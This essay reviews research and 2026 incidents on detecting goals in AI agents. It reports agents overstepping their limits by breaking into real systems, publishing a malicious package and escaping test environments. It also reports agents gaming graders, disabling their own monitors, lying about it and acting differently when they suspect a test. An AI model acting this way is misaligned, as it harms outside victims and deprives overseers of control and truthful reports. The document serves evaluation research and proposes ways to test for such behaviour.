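*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing the two settings. The researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic but generally behave normally elsewhere. A human auditor had two hours to examine these three models and two that had not been trained to sabotage, with help from an automated auditor that had produced about 2,100 test transcripts. He classified all five correctly. The clear examples of sabotage came mostly from agentic coding tasks.

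This result is weaker evidence that tools reveal goals than it seems, because the saboteurs had learned their sabotage largely from transcripts of agentic coding and could be expected to show it there. Two of them had no training in sabotaging answers to questions, yet they gave subtly flawed answers to questions about Anthropic's work more often than an innocent model did. Here the goal spread from agentic work to something like chat, where it was harder to see.

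Working alone, the automated auditor caught only one saboteur. It had detected the others' sabotage in individual transcripts but lost the evidence when it averaged over thousands of them. The models also weren't trained to hide, so the perfect score is weak evidence that a model that does hide would be caught.

No study seems to have planted an outcome preference in a model and compared how often it shows in chat and in agentic work. Such a study could train copies of one open model, some to favour malaria programmes, some to favour stray dogs, and some on similar material that favours neither. The training documents should describe what the model cares about without showing it giving advice or making payments. If they included such examples, the preference would show most clearly in whichever setting the examples came from, as may have happened with the saboteurs.

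Auditors who don't know which copy is which would then examine each one, some through chat alone and others by watching it do a bookkeeping job in which some simulated money is left over. Both groups should have the same amount of time, and the job shouldn't mention either cause. If chat audits found the preference 35% of the time and agentic audits 55%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 100 audits in each setting. These should cover many separately trained copies, because auditors of the same copy tend to miss the same things. Auditing the copies without a preference would show how often each kind of audit wrongly reports one.

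If the preference showed mainly in the bookkeeping, finding no sign of it in chat would be poor evidence against preferences of this kind. If it showed equally often in both, chat would be a better test than the revealing account suggests. The copies might also learn to rank malaria first but leave the money where it was. That would fit the ranking-only account, and would mean that the researchers had taught the copies to give an answer without teaching them to pursue a goal.

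## Testing with simulated dangerous tools

Researchers can test an agent that keeps a fund's books without giving it a real bank account. The model uses a tool by writing the tool's name and some values, such as a payee and an amount, and then reads the text that the harness sends back, for example "payment complete". It never sees the code that produces this text, so researchers can replace that code with a few lines that return a prepared reply. The model then reads the same tool name, description and reply as it would if money had moved.

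Researchers can similarly offer a model a harmful option that can't hurt anyone. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests what models would do with dangerous capabilities they don't have. Its scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI copying itself or gathering resources without permission). The model doesn't need to be able to do the harmful thing itself, because it is given a tool described as doing it. The tool doesn't actually do anything, and the run ends as soon as the model calls it.

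### A safe tool that never works

Each of the 979 scenarios gives the agent a job, a task and two tools that would complete it, one safe and one harmful. The prompt states that both tools achieve the same end. It also names the harmful tool, forbids its use and describes the damage it would do. The agent has to collect some information before it can use the safe tool, and every correct call then returns an error. The agent also learns that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, so it has no reason to change the call. It can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool.

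The researchers then applied one of six kinds of pressure: too little time, financial losses, scarce computing resources, threats to the agent, offers of more power, or hints that nobody was checking. Pairing every scenario with each kind of pressure gives 5,874 tasks. The pressure arrives in 12 messages of rising intensity, the first from automated systems and the last from people as senior as board members. The agent has up to 12 turns before the first message and up to 12 after each one. Its score is the share of tasks in which it calls the forbidden tool at least once, averaged over the four domains.

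The table shows six of the 12 models, all of them now well behind the best.

| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmful tool mildly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |

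Under pressure and with the original tool names, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 79.0%, and the 12 models averaged 46.9%. The models understood the rule. When Sehwag and colleagues asked whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models answered "no" over 99% of the time.

### Pressure or repetition

The first two columns look like a measure of what pressure does, but an agent without pressure has one round in which to call the forbidden tool, and an agent under pressure has up to 13. If the chance of a call in each round is h, and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one call is

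1 − (1 − h)¹³

For GPT-4o, h was 0.047 in the first round, which gives about 47% over 13 rounds. The observed figure was 46.1%, so GPT-4o's rise could have come from repetition alone. The same calculation gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, about half the observed figure, so something in the later rounds must have raised it. That could have been the pressure or the growing number of errors. For o3, the calculation gives 25%, well above the observed figure.

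This check is rough because some scenarios are more tempting than others. A model tends to fail early in those, which lowers the chance of failure in the remaining rounds. A better check would send some agents 12 neutral reminders instead of 12 increasingly urgent ones.

Giving up doesn't end a run either. The software sends the next pressure message, often from somebody more senior. GPT-4o gave up at about half of the pressure levels and was asked again each time. A model that refused eleven times and complied once would count as having failed. Sehwag and colleagues also found that over 90% of GPT-4o's forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message, which they interpreted as safety reasoning collapsing under pressure. The pattern may partly reflect the test's design, because a model that has just given up always receives a pressure message next.

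The comparison of names is much cleaner, because only the name changed. In one scenario, a tool whose original name described forcing access to log files was renamed "enable direct log access mode", while its description and warning stayed the same. o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, a nearly eightfold increase in the odds of a forbidden call. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.4.

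The prompt named the tool and spelled out the consequences, so a model that chose by consequences should have behaved much the same under either name, even if the milder one might give it some reason to doubt the warning. o4-mini seems to have been avoiding alarming words. Qwen may have done so too when it rejected a lettered option and then took the same action in its own words.

### Determination to finish the task

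Since both tools complete the same task, an agent that calls the harmful one isn't choosing the result it likes better. It is accepting some damage to avoid leaving the task undone. Let T be how much finishing the task counts for the agent, and H how much the damage and the broken rule count against it. Once the safe tool has failed, the agent calls the harmful one if

T > H

Pressure should raise T, and an alarming name should raise H. A model can therefore score highly without preferring the damage, either because it has a strong preference for finishing or because it has little preference against the damage.

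Sehwag and colleagues describe the threat as an agent without malice whose main motive is to complete its task. The models' explanations fit this description, since the most common was that the tool call was necessary for the task, and claims that it served a greater good were much rarer. Such explanations can be rationalisations, but we can account for the results without assuming a further goal.

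The 79% shows a lot about how Gemini 2.5 Pro behaves when someone blocks its work and keeps pressing, but it is very little evidence of which outcomes the model would pursue if left alone. Even so, an employer would want to know about this disposition, which an ordinary chat wouldn't reveal. *PropensityBench* calls such tendencies "latent inclinations toward misuse" in its abstract, which is fair only if the inclination is to misuse a tool when nothing else works.

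We would learn more from a version of the test in which the safe tool works, since it currently fails even in the condition without pressure. If an agent still used the harmful tool, the lack of an alternative couldn't be the reason, but convenience might be, because the harmful tool needs no inputs and the safe one does. A test for outcome preferences would need the two tools to lead to different outcomes, neither of which the task requires.

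### Harm that nobody asks for

*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) also uses simulated tools, but drops the broken tool and the mounting pressure. Nobody in its scenarios asks for anything harmful, and the agent always has at least one harmless option. In one scenario, an AI agent summarises patient records at an overwhelmed hospital, and a doctor wants the next summary quickly. The agent can keep summarising, or it can upload the records to an outside service to speed things up.

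Across 21 agents, the average rate of risky actions was 20.9%. The rate was 41.5% for disclosing sensitive data and 37.0% for deception, but only 0.3% for blackmail. Chen and colleagues attribute the risky actions to the agents' internal preferences, values or even latent objectives, because nothing outside the agent had gone wrong. This doesn't follow, because they wrote each scenario around a motive, such as saving effort or resisting shutdown. A result listed under "effort minimization" therefore shows what the scenario encouraged, not what the agent wanted. The scenarios about saving effort had the highest rate (26.0%), and those about resisting shutdown had a low one (15.8%). Chen and colleagues also read 20 of the failures themselves and found that in 16, the agent had recognised the competing values and put something like efficiency ahead of safety. This again looks more like eagerness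 to complete the task than a hidden aim of the agent's own.

They also varied the framing for one model, GPT-4.1, in 400 scenarios. A persona described as risk-tolerant took risky actions in 103 of them (25.75%) and a risk-averse one in 68 (17.00%), a difference of about three standard errors. Neither persona had any harmful intent. If describing the agent's character can change the rate this much, a good part of the behaviour comes from the role, which fits the creating account.

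The effect of telling the model that its actions are real is less certain. GPT-4.1 took risky actions in 21.25% of scenarios when told that its decisions had real consequences, and in 18.75% when told that everything was fictional. The difference is ten scenarios, which is less than one standard error if the two sets of runs are independent. Chen and colleagues call it a meaningful influence, though they describe shifts of up to two points from changing the model's sampling settings as marginal. In another of their tests, a safety instruction lowered the overall rate from 20% to 17%, but it removed the risky action in about 8% of scenarios and introduced one in another 5%, which suggests how much results can move between runs.

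GPT-4.1 also favored the risky action more often when acting as an agent than when answering questions. It judged the action ethical in 3.25% of cases and chose it over the safe one in 13.5%, but took it in 20% as an agent. However, the questions described the risky action explicitly, while the agent had to work through logs and messages on its own.

### A model that suspects a test

A safe tool that never works, next to a forbidden one that would, is not a subtle arrangement. A model that recognises it may behave differently from how it would at work, and this is the biggest threat to any test with simulated tools. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it may be in a test. (*PropensityBench* uses the same term for one of its six pressures, in which the agent hears that oversight is weakening.)

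In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

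A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, let alone acting on it. In Anthropic's audits, awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

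The direction matters because awareness can bias a test either way. Let s be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, and d the share of runs in real use in which it suspects one. Let r₁ be its rate of harmful action when suspicious and r₂ its rate when not. If suspicion has the same effect in both settings, and the settings are otherwise alike, then

rate in tests − rate in real use = (s − d) × (r₁ − r₂)

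Suppose the model is suspicious in 96% of test runs (s) and 16% of runs in real use (d, an invented figure). If it does harm in 1% of runs when suspicious and 11% when not, the test will show a harm rate of 1.4%, while the true rate in use is 9.4%. If those two rates are swapped, so that the model behaves worse when suspicious, the test will show 10.6%, while the true rate is 2.6%.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that injecting this awareness reduced it. Similarly, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed slightly more often when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in an evaluation.

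The opposite happened with Claude Mythos 5, which tried to attack real people during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the test in simulation and found that the model often decided, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. Suspecting a test seems to have removed a reason for restraint. The suspicion may also have been partly an excuse, since Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

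For this reason Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. The full version of *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* adds that some models also write this in real use. A model that will do harm whenever it believes it is in a simulation is dangerous if that belief is often wrong. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence when the model recognised the test.

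Researchers can't sort the runs just by reading what the model wrote, either. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 could identify evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed awareness of being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. By contrast, if Mythos 5.2 considers the possibility of a test in 96% of runs, only about 8 runs in 200 are left for comparison, and those 8 are probably unusual in other ways.

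### What realism can achieve

Under the formula, the bias disappears if the model is equally suspicious in tests and in real use (s = d), or if it behaves the same whether or not it is suspicious (r₁ = r₂). Making tests more realistic helps with the first condition. To simulate realistic deployment environments, AISI has built a tool on top of Petri, an open-source program for testing models' alignment. In their study of research sabotage, Souly and colleagues also examined whether models could tell evaluation from deployment.

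A simple check is to mix test transcripts with real ones and ask the model which are which. If it does no better than chance, it probably isn't recognising tests and behaving differently in them. A model that always suspects it is being tested would also do no better than chance, but its test results would still be representative because it is just as suspicious in real use.

But the check needs real transcripts to compare with, and there are hardly any for the most alarming scenarios, such as an agent being offered a forbidden chemical-weapons tool. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Mythos Preview privately suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts overall, and much more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with a lot of autonomy and discovering unethical information. That suspicion may be justified, because most such situations are tests. A bookkeeping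 job with some money left over is far more ordinary, so a test based on one is much easier to disguise.

To measure the second factor, the effect of suspicion itself, researchers have to change the model's suspicion while keeping the scenario fixed. They can do this by altering the model's internal activity, but only if they have access to it. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need this access because they otherwise can't deal with awareness that the model never puts into words.

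Realistic text matters far more in a test than a live connection to the real world. When AISI gave agents internet access during its cyber tests, to mirror the tools an attacker would have, the agents used it against real systems in a few runs. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls on internet access and the live monitoring that AISI has since introduced.

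### A safe test for an outcome preference

The bookkeeping agent's tools should therefore have no real effects. The payment tool writes each request to a log and returns a plausible receipt, and the machine it runs on has no connection to a bank or the internet.

If the agent realises that the payments are simulated, it has a good reason to do nothing, because no malaria programme will get any money whatever it does. The researchers could fix this by telling the agent, truthfully, that they will donate $1 to whichever charity it pays in the log. An agent that cares about malaria then has a reason to pay even if it is sure it is in a test. With 200 runs for each of two models, the donations would cost at most $400. As with an exit tool, the worst outcome is tolerable provided that both charities are respectable. However, the agent has to believe the promise, and the promise draws attention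 to the choice. The researchers should leave it out of some runs to see how much it changes the agent's behaviour.

Researchers should change one thing at a time. An agent that gets the payment tool should keep the same job title, instructions and number of reminders as before. The payees should have plain names, listed in shuffled order.

Before the first run, the researchers should decide which payments count and how far they expect the malaria-first and dogs-first models to differ. With 200 independent runs per model, they could reliably detect a gap of about 14 percentage points. They should also decide in advance what to do with runs in which the agent mentions a test. It is safest to keep them all in the main result, because researchers who can discard runs afterwards can usually find a reason to drop the inconvenient ones.

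Finally, some agents should do the same job with the same money left over, but with a tool that can pay only existing invoices. If a judge reading those transcripts still reports that the agent favoured malaria, the judge is mistaking ordinary bookkeeping for a preference. Copies of the agent with a planted preference would test whether the judge misses real preferences.

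## Incidents in which agents reached real systems

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered real computer systems without permission. Some had internet access, working passwords and many hours without supervision, so any aims of their own had more chance to show than in a chat or a simulated office.

Nearly all the agents were working on an assigned task, so their motives are hard to infer. An agent that breaks into a system only because its task seems to require it would probably stop once the task is finished or cancelled, and leave if it can. If it has another aim, it would probably carry on, or use its access for something that doesn't help with the task.

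### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic assessed four incidents from cybersecurity exercises in which a Claude model had to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text. Each prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed which systems the model was allowed to attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository people use to install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password that the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to break its fictional target, then attacked a real company with nearly the same name, downloaded its users' records and deleted an account. An internal research model broke into an unrelated system nearby after its target shut down on schedule. An early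 version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target, tried to abandon the exercise, and entered a stranger's machine when the command to stop didn't work.

The models had plenty of evidence that these systems were real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action in isolation, they judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions, and it thought the companies that installed its package were scripted characters. The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

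In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It later decided the models had misbehaved in two ways. They interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they kept trying to solve the task even when this could do harm, which it calls recklessness.

The best support for this view comes from experiments in which Anthropic edited a transcript and let the model continue from that point. When Anthropic strengthened the signs of a real internet just before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, roughly as often as before. If an honest mistake had been the only cause, the model should have gone ahead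 less often once the mistake was corrected. However, Mythos 5 did abandon this route when a line of text stated outright that the host was on the public internet.

Opus 4.7's behavior depended more on permission than on whether the company was real. The table shows what it did when rerun from a point during the attack.

| Added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the site or tried to bypass its login | Left the site alone |
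|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 31.3% |
| A record showing a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| A notice on the site forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 77.1% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Opus 4.7 stopped attacking the site after the ban, which suggests that it had done so because it thought the exercise allowed it. A model that wanted the company's data for its own purposes might have looked for a way around the ban.

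A more direct test is to offer the models an exit. Anthropic reran the research model and told it that it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. In every rerun, it left within four turns of finding its target gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times during the original incident. Neither model seems to have been using the exercise as an excuse to access other people's computers. But when the research model had already spent a while considering whether the internet was real, it left within ten turns in only 40% of reruns.

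Momentum may be part of the explanation, as with the agents that drifted while running a simulated investment fund. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder.

Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. This is some evidence against strong outcome preferences, particularly for Mythos 5, which searched online for cryptocurrency but only to buy a phone number it needed to register an email address. However, the four incidents comprised only seven runs. Even if those runs were independent, finding no other goal is compatible with a true rate of up to about 35%. Also, a model that believes the internet is simulated has no reason to use it to send money to a malaria programme.

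### Agents that worked for a swarm

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they did this mainly to cheat, by looking for answers to hacking problems they couldn't solve. They shared what they found on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's software.

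OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, and 93% of the problems that came up on the message board during the incident were among those 198. An unsolved problem was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. This is what we would expect if being stuck had driven the agents to break out, although agents with easier problems also finished sooner and had less time to get into trouble.

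Most of the agents already had the right answer, but many went on attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read online that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the extra attacks gained them nothing. Someone who didn't know what the agents had read might reasonably have concluded that they were after something else. To test whether an agent stops when its task is done, researchers therefore need to know what the agent believes the task requires.

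But some agents stopped working on their own problems and collected passwords, access and information for the group, which they called a "swarm". One wrote that it had diverged from its original challenge. Nobody at OpenAI had given them this aim, so this is the clearest case among these incidents of agents pursuing something that no person had assigned.

The aim seems to have come from the other agents. OpenAI lists four patterns that contributed to the incident, and one is that agents adopted goals from one another. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until another wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. This fits the creating account. Researchers could test whether the aim came from other agents by giving one of these agents the same access in a simulation with an empty message board. If it still collected far more passwords than its problem required, the other agents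 couldn't be the explanation. But passwords are useful for almost any goal, so collecting them wouldn't show which outcome the agent preferred.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

OpenAI now publishes reports of misbehaviour by its agents, and had published 19 by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most were about events in May or June that the company discovered or disclosed months later. In one incident, an agent found a funded cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it, reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned", and used it for a payment. This resembles the case of the bookkeeping agent with money left over, except that the payment served the task.

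Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, describes two cases from October that are harder to interpret. In one, a researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to search a Slack channel without posting any messages. When the system that monitors agents for misbehaviour stalled, the agent first decided that the rule against posting didn't apply to safety alerts. It then reversed that decision and had a second agent empty the lists of people who receive the alerts, so the monitor kept recording but its alerts reached nobody.

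In the other case, a user asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to copy part of another program. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor, but it removed the monitor because the program it was copying didn't have one. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it falsely said no.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers it possible that the agents' behavior was "benign" over-persistence, but told the public that it had no "satisfying explanation". The agents may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may have a particular tendency to evade it. That uncertainty seems right, because both agents had a reason connected with their instructions, but Astra's denial did not help it complete its task.

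The denial could also come from a general habit of hiding mistakes. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, it found that the model had often left notes advising its later self to conceal errors. Researchers could ask Astra to copy a program that lacks some other component, such as a usage counter. If it removed the counter and lied about it as often as it did with the monitor, the monitor would have had no special importance.

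OpenAI plans paired evaluations to distinguish its two explanations. It also plans reruns from the same point and tests of the models' internal activity. If the agents did remove monitors more often than other components, they might want to avoid interruptions to their work or to be free to do something else. One pair of evaluations could compare a monitor that can halt a job with one that only keeps records. An agent that cares only about finishing the job should have much less reason to remove the monitor that can't halt it.

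Another of OpenAI's reports describes behavior that looks more like that of a model with its own aims. During training, an unreleased version of Astra wrote 27 notes telling itself, among other things, that it didn't answer to corporations or governments and had no obligation to be subservient. But the wording closely resembles jailbreak prompts that people share online, so the model may have been repeating text it had learned. The notes would be more worrying if copies of the model that read them began refusing tasks or working towards the same outcome in unrelated jobs.

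### Rival agents and a rejected contribution

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes agents that stopped rival agents in a shared workspace. This could be an extreme way of finishing a job, since agents in *ClashBench* often interfered with other tasks to get a processor or a meeting room. The same report, as thezvi paraphrases it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls a model "coherently misaligned" if it is directed at a goal that its developer disfavours. An agent that stops a rival only to finish its assigned work doesn't clearly meet that definition. An agent that also stopped rivals that weren't in its way, or kept them from returning after its own work was done, would be more likely to meet it. Researchers could test for this by giving each agent enough computing power and its own files, then checking whether it still stops rivals.

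In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting library Matplotlib. He had rejected code that the agent submitted. The agent may have been trying to pressure him into accepting the code, which would be a reckless way of pursuing its task. It may also have been acting out a character, since owners of OpenClaw agents can describe the agent's personality in a text file. If it had a lasting wish to harm Shambaugh, or to stop maintainers from rejecting code written by AI, it would have been pursuing an outcome that nobody had assigned.

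*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators have access to activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. In this case, the owner's instructions and the personality file would be especially useful. Running the same model many times with a blank personality file and the same rejection would show how much the assigned personality contributed to the attack. If the agent kept attacking Shambaugh after somebody else had accepted the code, the original task would no longer explain the attacks.

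### What a count of incidents leaves out

Three of Anthropic's four incidents came from a scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet. Those three comprised six runs, or about one in 23,500. Nobody knows how many of the 141,000 runs gave Claude a chance to attack a real system, so the rate at which it does so when it can is unknown. That rate would be about 0.004% if all of the runs gave it the chance, but 10% if only 60 combined an open connection with a task that Claude couldn't otherwise finish.

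Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. The models would probably do this less often in ordinary work, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke them in the exercise, and they were right when they concluded that the situation was fake.

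The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. Anthropic's first scan missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January and was found in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no further cases as serious as these four. thezvi objects to Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal a pervasive problem, because the company noticed the first break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. This is a good reason not to treat the earlier lack of reported incidents as strong evidence against a pervasive problem, though the wider search partly answers the objection for attacks of this kind.

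Companies also choose what to publish. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on a German wiki, and that OpenAI then acknowledged that it had kept quiet about its agents writing to outside websites. OpenAI's new system for reporting such cases is voluntary.

The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic and 3 from OpenAI. The Anthropic cases come from the long reports that the company publishes with its models. Because the counts depend on how much each company publishes, they can't be used to compare how often the companies' agents misbehave.

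A count of incidents can also combine events with little in common. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped the summer's cases together even though the failures differed. OpenAI's agents found their own way out, while Anthropic had accidentally left a connection open.

Break-ins are also much easier to notice than a slight bias in an agent's work. A break-in leaves traces on the victim's computers, and Anthropic's wider search began by looking for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. That search could not have found an agent that slightly favoured malaria programmes when it summarised grant applications.
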